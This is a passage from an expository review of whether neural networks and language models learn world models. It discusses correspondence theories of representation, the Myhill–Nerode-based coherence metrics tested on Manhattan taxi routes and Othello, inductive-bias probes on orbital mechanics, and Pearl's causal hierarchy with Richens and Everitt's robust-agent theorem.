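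Williams therefore asks whether the model's processing is sensitive to the internal relation. His best evidence is a 2024 study by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick. When they asked models for the capital of Poland, certain layers added a vector to the activations that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other prompts could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37 percent of cases. The result suggests that the models use one relation between countries and cities, but such use has to be shown separately for every relation.

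Williams then asks whether success depends on how well the internal structure matches the world. He defines success by the model's training. Next-token prediction favours probable words, whether or not they are true. Many chatbots are trained further on people's ratings of how helpful, honest and harmless their answers are, so an answer can be rated lower because it is false. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków tomorrow and hardly anyone noticed, "Warsaw" would be wrong for a model with this further training but still right for one trained only to predict the next token.

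Whether we judge a state by the facts or by how well it predicts text can reverse the result of an experiment. Suppose that 80 percent of writers who complete "The capital of Australia is" write Canberra and the rest write Sydney. A model that has learned only to predict text does best by matching that share, for an average loss of 0.50. If an edit makes its activations match the real capitals more closely and raises the probability of Canberra to 0.99, the model gives the correct answer more often, but its average loss rises to 0.93.

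Williams proposes comparing two such edits. One would bring the activations closer to the real relations between countries and capitals, and the other closer to word statistics, which may link Australia to Sydney and Nigeria to Lagos. The model should be exploiting the correspondence whose improvement helps it more, as measured by its training objective. In 2023 Yida Chen and colleagues did part of this. They pushed the activations of two models towards or away from a city's correct coordinates, then asked which country the city was in. Pushing them away greatly reduced accuracy, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. But the models had learned only to predict text, so Williams thinks the experiment should have scored the probability of their answers as text. The experiment also did not test the rival correspondence with word statistics.

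### Does training select for the world or for text?

The comparison with the frog counts against the claim that a model trained only on prediction represents the world. A frog that snaps at a pellet gets no food, so its feedback depends on more than how the object looks. Next-token prediction has no such check, so a match between the model's state and the world seems to help only because what people write tends to follow the world. Shea excludes this kind of indirect explanation.

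Williams replies that a model might represent the world as a step towards predicting text. To continue a passage written by someone bad at geography, it might start from the real capitals and then adjust its answer. The first step would work because it matched the real capitals, even if the final output was false. This could also be efficient, since the model could use one set of facts for many kinds of writer. But a model could instead start from the most common answers and adjust them for careful writers, so the reply shows only that representing the world is possible.

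Games can't settle this question. Williams's comparison works only where the world and the text have different structures, but in the four rooms the legal moves determine the room exactly. The moves and rules also determine an Othello position, whereas a street can be blocked without anyone having written about it. Millière and Buckner regard the Othello network as a clear case of exploited correspondence, because edits to its internal board change its moves in the right way. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They note that the rules of Othello, like a grammar, permit some moves and not others, and doubt that modelling them shows a grasp of physical processes.

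Further training on ratings gives a stronger reason to expect representations of the world. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière develop this argument in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. The grounding problem is how symbols come to be about things, given that a dictionary defines words only with other words. In Millière and Buckner's summary of the proposed answer, the training text links a model causally, though indirectly, to the world through the people who wrote it, and training on human preferences can select internal states because they help to produce accurate answers. On this view, a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent the world. Williams relies more on structure than on causal links, but he agrees that this later training makes a difference.

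If raters share a misconception, however, training on their ratings will favour it. Feedback from running a program and checking its result depends less on anyone's opinion, but it covers only what the check can measure. It is also unclear when the state acquired its function. The map that a probe finds may have formed during next-token prediction, and later training may have affected only how the model phrases its answers. Researchers could test this by running Williams's comparison on the same model before and after the later training.

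### Meaning without a practice of giving reasons

All these theories assume that an internal state can be correct or incorrect because of its structure, causes and history. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that meaning and correctness instead depend on a shared human practice. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein and on Robert Brandom, who describes meaning in terms of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who says that the keys are in the tin takes on a commitment. Others can ask how she knows, and if she has no good answer they can stop relying on her. People assess a language model's sentences in the same way, but Fenoglio holds that the model itself undertakes no commitments. Making it more capable would not change this, because it would still lack a position in the practice.

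Fenoglio concludes from Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule that no fact about an isolated system settles whether it is following a rule correctly. Suppose a network predicts legal moves for 90 moves and then goes wrong. We could say that it broke the rule "track the room", or that it followed the rule "track the room for 90 moves, then do something else". Its behaviour doesn't show which rule it was supposed to follow.

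Defenders of function can appeal to the network's training history. If training also penalised bad predictions on long strings, what the network does at move 91 is a mistake. If all the training strings were shorter, the answer is less clear, but a defender can still point out that the network succeeded on them by changing its state in step with the rooms, and that this explanation makes no exception for move 91.

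Another reply is that the demand for reasons excludes too much if it applies to every representation. Rats don't justify their routes to one another, yet a map in the hippocampus may explain how they find food. Fenoglio can accept this if his objection concerns only communication and the standing of what is said. Shea offers his theory for states simpler than beliefs, desires and conscious states, which he sets aside. So a network could contain a map of the rooms in Shea's sense without making assertions in Brandom's.

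A third reply accepts that practice matters. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that our ordinary, reliable practice of recognising answers to questions applies to chatbots as it does to people. On Fenoglio's account, this shows only how people treat the output, because the chatbot bears none of the consequences when it is wrong. He leaves open whether some future institution could give an artificial system a position of its own, but denies that any test of present abilities could show that it has such a position.

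Fenoglio's objection therefore applies to the claim that a model knows the streets of a city and can vouch for its directions, but not to the narrower claim that the model's activations contain a street map, which the model uses to predict turns.

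## Checking whether outputs are coherent over whole sequences

Probes and edits require access to a network's activations, which developers of commercial models rarely give outsiders. The coherence test that Vafa and colleagues proposed in 2024 needs only the network's outputs and a world whose rules the tester knows. It relies on the fact that two sequences leading to the same state of such a world allow the same continuations.

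### What it means to recover a finite automaton

A finite automaton consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of tokens, a transition function that gives the next state for every state and token, a starting state, and a set of accepting states. For the four rooms, the states are A to D plus a "reject" state for a walker who has tried to go through a wall. The tokens are L and R, the walker starts in A, and every state except the reject state is accepting. The walker cannot leave the reject state, so one illegal move makes the whole sequence invalid. For example, RRL is valid and RRRR is invalid.

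Let *V*(*q*) be the set of valid sequences of one or more moves from state *q*. Let *G*(*s*) be the set of sequences that a network can generate after reading *s*, which means that it gives every token in them a probability above zero. The network recovers the automaton if, for every accepting state *q* and every sequence *s* that leads to *q*,

*G*(*s*) = *V*(*q*)

To recover the four rooms, a network must be able to generate every valid sequence and no invalid one. The size of the probabilities doesn't matter, so the network could do this and still be wrong about how often the walker makes each move.

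Vafa and colleagues prove that a network recovers the automaton if and only if its next-token predictions are exact, meaning that after every valid sequence it gives a positive probability to every legal token and zero to every illegal one. One direction is immediate because a single token is a sequence of length one. The other holds because a sequence is valid exactly when each of its tokens is legal where it appears, so a network whose predictions are right for every single token is also right for every sequence.

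The proof requires perfect predictions, so it doesn't justify judging a network by how often its next move is legal, as earlier studies did with networks trained on chess and Othello. A predictor can be nearly perfect without tracking the state at all. The paper's example is a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the state is the number of discs in each column. The predictor always gives each column a one in seven chance. If the board has 1,000 rows, a column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so no column is full in 1000⁷ of the 1001⁷ possible states, or 99.3 percent of them. In those states, the predictor is exactly right about which moves are legal.

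### The Myhill–Nerode theorem

The Connect 4 predictor fails only when a column fills up, which can be many moves away. A theorem by John Myhill and Anil Nerode explains why a test may have to look that far ahead. Call two sequences equivalent if the same continuations are valid after both. They proved that a finite automaton can describe a set of sequences if and only if sequences fall into finitely many groups of equivalent ones. The smallest such automaton has one state for each group. For any two of its states, some continuation is therefore valid from one and invalid from the other, but the shortest such continuation may be long.

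The continuation that separates two states, by being valid from only one of them, may be longer than one move. This is the case with rooms B and C, where RR is valid only from B and LL only from C. Vafa and colleagues show two Connect 4 boards that take at least four moves to separate. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are valid from both boards.

### Boundaries, precision and recall

Vafa and colleagues turn the theorem into a measurement by collecting continuations that separate two states. The boundary from state *q*₁ to state *q*₂ contains every sequence that is valid from *q*₁ but becomes invalid from *q*₂ only at its last token. From B to C, the boundary sequences of up to four moves are RR, LRRR and RLRR. In the last two, the walker first steps away and comes back.

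The network also has a boundary, made up of continuations it accepts after *s*₁, which leads to *q*₁, but rejects after *s*₂, which leads to *q*₂. Trained networks hardly ever output a probability of exactly zero, so Vafa and colleagues count a token as accepted if its probability is above a threshold *ε*, usually 0.01, and a sequence as accepted if all its tokens are. *E* is the true boundary and *Ê* is the network's. |*X*| is the number of members of a set *X*, and *X* \ *Y* is the set of members of *X* that are not in *Y*.

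boundary recall = |*E* ∩ (*G*(*s*₁) \ *G*(*s*₂))| / |*E*|

boundary precision = |*Ê* ∩ (*V*(*q*₁) \ *V*(*q*₂))| / |*Ê*|

Recall is the share of the true differences that the network makes, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are true. Suppose a network is right about every sequence of up to four moves after R, which leads to room B. After RR, which leads to room C, it rightly rejects another RR, but wrongly accepts LRRR and RLRR and wrongly rejects LRL. The true boundary is RR, LRRR and RLRR, while the network's boundary is RR and LRL. The network has found one of the three true sequences, so its recall is 1/3. Its precision is 1/2 because LRL is valid from both rooms and so doesn't belong in the boundary.

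The distinction metric is the average precision and recall over pairs of sequences that lead to different states. The compression metric uses pairs that lead to the same state, such as R and RRL, which both end in B. The true boundary between a state and itself is empty, so recall is undefined and anything in the network's boundary is a mistake. The pair scores 1 if the network's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise.

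Three simple predictors for the four rooms show why both metrics are necessary.

| Predictor | Is its top move always legal? | Compression, R against RRL | Recall, R against RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts both moves everywhere | No | 1 | 0 |
| Accepts only the reverse of the last move | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Tracks the room | Yes | 1 | 1 |

The first predictor gets a perfect compression score because it treats all sequences alike, including those it should treat alike. The second never makes an illegal move, but it accepts only L after R and only R after RRL, although both sequences leave the walker in the same room.

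### Taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues based their main experiment on records of New York taxi rides from early 2014. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links, with a two-way street counted as two links. Each state consists of the current intersection and the destination, which gives about 21 million states, plus one for a finished ride.

They made three sets of training routes. The first had 2.9 million routes, each the shortest path for a ride. The second had 31 million shortest paths, found using 50 versions of the street map with random delays added to imitate traffic. The third had 91 million random walks through the streets, each of random length and unrelated to the rides.

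The compression test starts with a random state and two different routes of equal length that lead to it. The network generates 30 continuations after the first route, and the pair of routes fails if the network gives any token in any of those continuations a probability of 0.01 or less after the second. The distinction test uses 1,000 random pairs of states and looks for true differences within five moves. The table also shows the two older tests, which are the share of top predictions that are legal and the accuracy of a linear probe for the current intersection.

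| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with delays | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The older tests barely separate the three trained networks, but the new ones separate them clearly. The random-walk network tells states apart almost perfectly but fails half the time to recognise that two routes have led to the same state. Its distinction scores need some caution because two states drawn at random from 21 million are almost never neighbours, so a network that confused only adjacent corners could still score close to 1.

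The shortest-path networks may score low either because they have a faulty map of the streets or because of the rides they were trained on. A taxi that always takes the shortest path skips most legal turns, so a network trained on such rides may give a legal turn a tiny probability. If that probability falls below the threshold, the test counts the turn as rejected, even though the network has only learned which turns the driver prefers.

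The detour experiment helps to decide between these causes because it uses no threshold. The network gives directions one turn at a time. All streets stay open, but with a fixed probability Vafa and colleagues replace the network's turn with another legal one that still leaves a route to the destination. The figures below are the shares of rides that were valid when the replacement turns were chosen at random.

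| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with delays | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

After one detour, the taxi is at some corner with some destination, and the rest of the ride is an ordinary shortest path from there. A network that treated all routes to that corner alike would continue as it does on an ordinary ride. The shortest-path networks did not, so the policy of taking shortest paths can't alone explain their low scores. The random-walk network performed well until detours made up most of the ride. At a detour rate of 75 percent, its score fell to 0.51 when Vafa and colleagues always substituted the legal turn it ranked lowest.

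### Drawing the implied map

They also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. Each network gave directions for 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination. An algorithm followed each ride, adding the real street when a turn was legal and a false street when it was not. It chose the false street that allowed the largest number of the following turns. It allowed only one street per direction at each corner, and limited the number of streets per corner and their length. From the random-walk network's directions, it drew streets labelled north-west that run east, and others that pass over neighbouring streets. It could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 rides.

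To check whether a few random mistakes could distort the map this much, Vafa and colleagues randomly changed directions in 20 percent of the rides on the true map, the same share that the network got wrong. The resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. This rules out random mistakes, but the network's errors could follow some other pattern. Beckmann and colleagues have since found a faithful map inside the same network, so the drawings are best taken as a picture of the directions it gives.

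### Othello games and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues applied the same metrics to two Othello networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained, one on random games and one on championship games. The two had done about equally well on the older tests. The random-games network, whose board Li, Hopkins and colleagues could decode and edit, scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The championship network scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10 percent of each network's moves with random legal ones, 97 percent of the random-games network's games remained valid, compared with 5 percent of the championship network's.

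The random-game network therefore passes the tests for decoding, causal use and coherence, which makes it the strongest positive case so far. The compression test was probably easy in one respect, though. Vafa and colleagues took the boards from 1,000 random games and kept only those that at least two games had reached. Random games seldom share a board after the opening, so the test probably covered mostly early positions.

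In the third experiment, Vafa and colleagues prompted language models with statements about how three people are seated in three seats. The state is the set of arrangements that the statements allow. "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" lead to the same state, because each leaves B and C at the two ends in either order. The model then has to judge whether a further statement is possible. For each of 100 states, the researchers tried five further statements after two different descriptions of it, and the model failed if its answer on any of the five differed between the two descriptions.

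| Model | Solves the full puzzle | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

(Vafa and colleagues write that no model exceeded 40 percent on compression, but their own results give Qwen 1.5 53 percent.)

GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed all the seats. Its score of 0.21 is low, but the scoring is severe. If a model judged each statement correctly 84 percent of the time, with independent errors, the two answers in a pair would agree 73 percent of the time, and all five pairs would agree only 21 percent of the time. GPT-4 was inconsistent, but a model that was usually right could get the same score.

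None of these results describe current systems, because the taxi and Othello networks each learned one narrow kind of sequence and the language models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Later applications

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, retrained the shortest-path taxi network and got nearly the same scores as the original: 0.108 for compression, 0.357 and 0.210 for distinction, and 0.692 with 1 percent detours. They then trained networks to predict up to eight tokens ahead while also matching their own later activations. The best compression score rose to 0.143, but distinction precision in that network fell from 0.357 to 0.285, so part of the gain may come from treating all routes more alike. If training on shortest-path routes is what limits these networks, better training objectives may not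 help much.

Chess is a common test because its rules are exact but it has far too many positions to list. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the opening moves of real games and told it to write out the position. They then drew random four-move sequences that were legal from the written position and measured what share were also legal from the true one. The average share fell from about 0.6 after 5 moves to 0.015 for the longest games, which they cut at up to 50 moves, although the chance of a legal next move stayed close to 1. A wrong position can differ from the true one by a single piece and still allow most of the same next moves. GPT-4o's results also depended on the wording of the prompt, so a low score may partly reflect trouble with writing out a board.

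*Chess-World-Model* (2026) instead trains networks to output the complete position after every move. This measures which kinds of network can learn to track a state when trained to do so. It doesn't show whether a network trained only on moves would learn to track it.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object to the acceptance threshold as ad hoc. They use a weaker standard, soundness, which requires the network's top prediction to be legal after every valid sequence. To show that a network is unsound, an opponent plays legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. The most effective opponent looks one move ahead and picks the move that maximizes the probability the network gives to any single illegal reply.

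They tested 24 chess networks, and none was sound. On ordinary test games, the best ones had predicted legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 percent of the time. One of these, trained on 16 million human games, made an illegal move against this opponent in a little under 40 percent of games that began with 10 moves from its training data, and in 86 percent of games that began with 60 random legal moves. Opponents who chose the move that the network considered least likely, as in Vafa and colleagues' adversarial detours, did roughly as well as those who moved at random.

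This method can expose a bad model, but passing it proves little. In the four rooms, the rule "reverse the last move" is sound even though it keeps no record of the room. Balogh and Jelasity chose soundness because Mark Gold showed in 1967 that no learner can be sure of identifying such a set of sequences exactly from valid examples alone. Full recovery in Vafa and colleagues' sense is therefore an ideal, and in practice a network should be judged by how close it comes.

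Laufer and Kleinberg offer one way to express closeness in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*. A language model (*ε*, *δ*)-matches an automaton if its probabilities differ by at most *ε* between sequences that lead to the same state, and by at least *δ* on the continuations that separate different states. Because *ε* limits how much the probabilities may differ, rather than setting a cut-off for accepting a token, a small change in probability has only a small effect.

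Compression and distinction can also be measured inside a network. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) studies transformers that write out intermediate steps as they track a state. For two prompts that lead to the same state, compression is the number of neurons active on both prompts divided by the number active on at least one. For two prompts that lead to different states, distinction is 1 minus that ratio. The paper concludes that these transformers do recover the automaton. This version needs the activations, so it loses the main advantage of the original.

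### How the settings change the scores

Vafa and colleagues repeated the taxi tests with other thresholds, using smaller samples. For the random-walk network, the results were as follows.

| Threshold *ε* | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

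A low threshold accepts nearly everything, as the first of the three simple predictors does, and a high one rejects uncommon legal turns. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network is incoherent at every threshold, and it never scores 1 on all three measures. But at a threshold of 0.0001 it comes much closer than the headline figure of 0.50 suggests.

Compression is so sensitive because a single mismatch makes a pair fail. If the network gives a legal turn a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after the other, the pair fails at a threshold of 0.01. With 30 continuations of, say, 50 turns each, testing a pair takes 1,500 comparisons. If one comparison in 1,000 went wrong at random, 78 percent of pairs would fail.

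The length of the continuations has a similar effect. The random-walk network's compression score is 1.00 when the continuations are a single turn long and 0.50 when they run to the end of the ride. When Beckmann and colleagues lengthened the continuations by moving the destination farther away, keeping both routes the same, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. In Harang and colleagues' test, if each further move were valid with probability 0.88, the same written position would score 0.88 with one move, 0.60 with four and 0.28 with ten. A test needs long continuations because short ones may not separate the states, but long ones also give a network more chances to fail for other reasons. A single score therefore means little without its threshold and length, and it is better to report scores at several settings.

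### Worlds without an automaton, and states that leave no trace

Someone has to write down the rules before any of these tests can be used. This is easy for board games and street maps, but nobody has an automaton for the things people write about, so the metrics can't be applied to a language model's general knowledge. The seating puzzles cover only a tiny, artificial part of that knowledge. Vafa and colleagues later studied planets in orbit, whose positions vary continuously, using tests that train a network further on new tasks.

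Even when the automaton is known, the metrics treat two states as different only if different continuations are valid from them. In the ring of four rooms, without an end marker, every continuation is valid after every sequence, so by the Myhill–Nerode theorem the smallest automaton has one state. A predictor that always gives L and R one half each recovers this automaton perfectly and scores 1 for compression, and there are no two states to distinguish. A network that tracked all four rooms would get the same score. With an end marker that can appear only in A, the smallest automaton has four room states plus one for a finished walk. B and D are then separate states, for example, because L followed by the end marker is valid from B but not from D.

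A test that checks only which tokens are valid can miss states that differ in how probable they make each token. In the Mess3 process, any token can follow each of the three hidden states, so the smallest automaton again has only one state. The transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on this process represented how probable each hidden state was, but on the compression test it would do no better than a predictor that gives every token a one-in-three chance.

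## Checking predictions under change: counterfactuals, interventions and new tasks

The coherence tests assume that the world stays as it was during training. Someone who knows a building can predict what would happen if a wall went up between two rooms, even though no past walk shows it. Researchers who ask for prediction under change want a world model to answer such questions, as well as predict what usually happens next.

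### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question. Association questions are about what to expect when we see something. Intervention questions are about what happens if somebody changes something in the world. Earlier sections used "intervention" to mean a change to a network's activations. Counterfactual questions, in Pearl's narrow sense, are about what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different.

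Questions at the three levels can have three different answers, even about the same door. Suppose that each time the walker in the four rooms enters B, the door to C is open with probability 0.7, and that the walker can always come back through it from C. The walker sees the door and goes left if it is closed, or tosses a coin if it is open. The training data record the moves and the rooms but not whether the door was open.

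A structural causal model describes how each thing depends on its causes, with some chance coming in from outside:

- Door: open with probability 0.7, otherwise closed.
- Move: R if the door is open and the coin lands heads, otherwise L.
- Next room: C after R if the door is open, B after R if it is closed, and A after L.

To find the effect of an intervention, we replace the line for whatever somebody changes and keep the other lines the same. If somebody makes the walker go right, the second line becomes "Move: R", which Pearl writes as do(R).

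| Level | Question about a walker in B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The walker goes right. Does it reach C? | 1 |
| Intervention | Somebody makes the walker go right. Does it reach C? | 0.7 |
| Counterfactual | The walker went left. Would it have reached C by going right? | 0.54 |

To get the last answer, we first find the probability that the door was open given that the walker went left. The walker goes left with the door open on 35 percent of visits and with the door closed on 30 percent, so this probability is 0.35 / 0.65, or about 0.54. We then set the move to R, which leads to C only if the door was open.

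A network that predicts these data perfectly learns the first answer. It can't learn the second from them, because the records would be exactly the same in a building without a door where the walker goes right from B 35 percent of the time out of habit. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a theorem by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues showing more generally that answers at the level of association are almost never enough to settle every question at the level of intervention.

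### Closing the door between B and C

Now suppose somebody permanently bricks up the door. A walker who starts in A can only go back and forth between A and B, so of the 231 strings of up to ten moves that used to be legal, only ten are still possible, one of each length. In a table that stores the old answer for each string, 221 entries are now for strings that can't occur, and five of the other ten are wrong because they still allow R from B. A transition table needs changes only to its two entries for that door. It then gives the right answer after a string of any length and shows that no walk from A can reach D.

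A fair test has to give the system information about what has changed, because even somebody with a perfect floor plan would walk into a new wall that nobody had mentioned. A person can edit the entries in a transition table, but nobody knows in advance where such an entry might be in a network trained on strings. Researchers therefore describe the change in the input, train the network further on a few examples, or set it a new task that depends on the same states.

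Every street stayed open in the detour test on the taxi network, so the test was not a change of this kind, although Quanta Magazine describes it as blocking 1 percent of the streets.

### Maps, orreries and simulators

Jacob Andreas's 2024 scheme for grading models can be used to specify how much change a model must cover. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* illustrates it with the solar system. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury and Earth will be tomorrow. An orrery shows both, but not how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun's mass increased by 5 percent, which a simulator that includes gravity can show.

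We can answer that last question with Newton's laws. If the extra mass appeared suddenly, Earth would be moving too slowly to stay on its present, nearly circular orbit. It would move into an elliptical orbit, and its closest distance to the Sun would be about 91 percent of its present distance. The year would shorten to about 332 days, while an orrery's gears would still give 365.

Mitchell places word vectors that reflect geography at the level of the map, and a language model's record of who is doing what in a story at about the level of the orrery. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she also compares the board decoded from the Othello network to an orrery. She knew of little evidence that language models contain anything like a causal simulator.

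A readable state may therefore not be enough. We can tell where the walker is from the room number, but not what R will do once somebody has closed a door. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested LeWorldModel in an environment with two rooms and found that its predictions could fail while its state stayed readable. In one case, the error in its prediction of a future position rose from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels, while the error of the probe that reads the state rose only from 1.13 to 1.66.

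### Inductive-bias probes

Vafa and colleagues (2025) test a network by how it generalises from further training. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to learn when several fit its examples. A network that has learned the four rooms should generalise by room. If it learns in further training that the answer for RR is 1, it should also answer 1 for RLRR, because both strings end in room C.

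For their experiment on a line of five positions, Vafa and colleagues tossed a coin for each position to give it the label 0 or 1. They trained the network further on 100 strings with the labels of the positions where they ended, then recorded its answers for other strings. They did this 100 times with new coin tosses, starting from the same network each time. If *m̂*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*) is the network's answer for string *x* after training on dataset *D*, and *φ*(*x*) is the true state, the two scores are

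R-IB = P(*m̂*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*) = *m̂*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x′*) | *φ*(*x*) = *φ*(*x′*))

D-IB = 1 − P(*m̂*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*) = *m̂*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x′*) | *φ*(*x*) ≠ *φ*(*x′*))

R-IB is high if the network gives the same answer for strings that end in the same state, and D-IB is high if it gives different answers for strings that end in different states. Two states get the same label half the time by chance, so even a perfect learner would often give the same answer for different states. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The untrained networks in the table started from a random state and learned the same small tasks.

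| Network | Five positions, R-IB | Five positions, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network), untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On the line of positions, training on moves improved both of the LSTM's scores but only one of the transformer's. On Othello, the trained transformer was no better than an untrained one at treating the same board alike, and it was worse at telling boards apart. As on the line of positions, every network gave more similar answers for boards with the same legal moves than for boards with different legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network further to write out the whole Othello board, it often wrote a wrong board that still had the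 right legal moves.

This is hard to reconcile with the edits to an Othello network's internal board, which changed its moves almost exactly as they should. The two results come from different networks, but they could both hold for one network. A network might use the board to find legal moves but, when trained further on 100 examples, rely on something else in its activations that happens to fit the labels, such as the last move. A low score would then show that the network doesn't generalise by the board, not that it has no board. The Othello test also covered few positions. Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings of ten moves, all leading to one board, and the positions along the way, so that a network couldn't score well just by noticing that two games contain the same moves in another order.

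The scores have a practical use, since networks that scored better were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as judging which colour has more discs.

### The planetary orbits

Kepler's ellipses predicted the positions of planets very well, but they did not describe forces and applied to little else. Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that Newton's contribution was ideas that could "generalize to new tasks". To test whether a network had learned something more like Kepler's ellipses or Newton's ideas, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems of one to ten planets, wrote each as a sequence of positions, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its *R*² was above 0.9999.

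In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of that state, and trained the network further on each. After this training, the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

They then asked for the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

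*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. After further training on 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. A simple method that had the true state and looked up the two most similar known cases predicted them well.

Next, they trained the network to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). Three of the five leave out the distance, and none contains both masses and the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law for every sample from the predictions of a model that was given the true state.

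A reasonable objection to part of this test is that a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a network that reads only positions can't determine that mass or, therefore, the strength of the force. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the further training, so that only the distance still varied. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, and the search again found a wrong formula, *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*<sup>*r*</sup>.

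The experiment shows that the network's skill with orbits didn't carry over to forces, so the network is an orrery on Andreas's scale. It doesn't show that the network has five laws of gravity, because symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions are bad, the formula may describe little more than their errors. Still Water's *AI Planetary World Model Error (Harvard/MIT)* reports that leading language models of the time were just as incoherent on the orbit test, but that is a blog's summary, and newer models may do better.

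### Why a robust agent must have a causal model

Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must have learned if it copes with change. They measure the agent's regret, which is how much less its policy is expected to gain than the best possible policy. They prove that if the regret stays small under a large enough set of changes, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. The model shows which variables affect which, and with what probabilities. It is exact if the regret is zero, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret while the regret is small.

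The proof relies on finding the point where the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent bets on whether the door from B to C is open and wins 1 if it bets correctly. We tell it that somebody has shut the door with probability *q* and otherwise left it alone. The door is then open with probability 0.7(1 − *q*), which falls to one half when *q* is about 0.29, so the best policy is to bet on "open" until that point. An observer who knows nothing about the door but sees the agent switch at 0.29 can calculate that the door is normally open with probability 0.5 / (1 − 0.29), or about 0.70. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, it might switch anywhere between 0.25 and 0.32, and the observer's estimate would fall between 0.67 and 0.74.

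The theorem requires that the agent's decision not affect the environment, so it covers bets and diagnoses but not the walker, whose moves change its room. Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan published an extension to such cases in 2025. The best decision must also depend on the state of the environment, since otherwise an agent could do well by always choosing the same thing. The agent has to cope with changes to every variable that affects the outcome, including variables it can't observe, though it may be told what the change is. Each change has to act on a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as forcing the door shut. The theorem holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions are a few finely balanced ones in which some causes never affect the best decision.

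Nobody can check an agent against so many changes, so nobody can use the theorem directly to certify a real system. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned a less complete model. The theorem also shows only that the agent's policy contains the same information as the model, and a probe might still fail to read that information. A related theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025) starts from the range of goals an agent can reach.

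The result also limits what training can achieve. If an agent learns only from records of which symptoms go with which diseases, the frequencies alone don't show whether the disease causes the symptom or the reverse. Without further assumptions, no training method could make the agent robust to changes in both the disease and the symptom. Language models may be better placed, because people write about experiments and their results as well as what they happen to see.

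### When an action counts as an intervention

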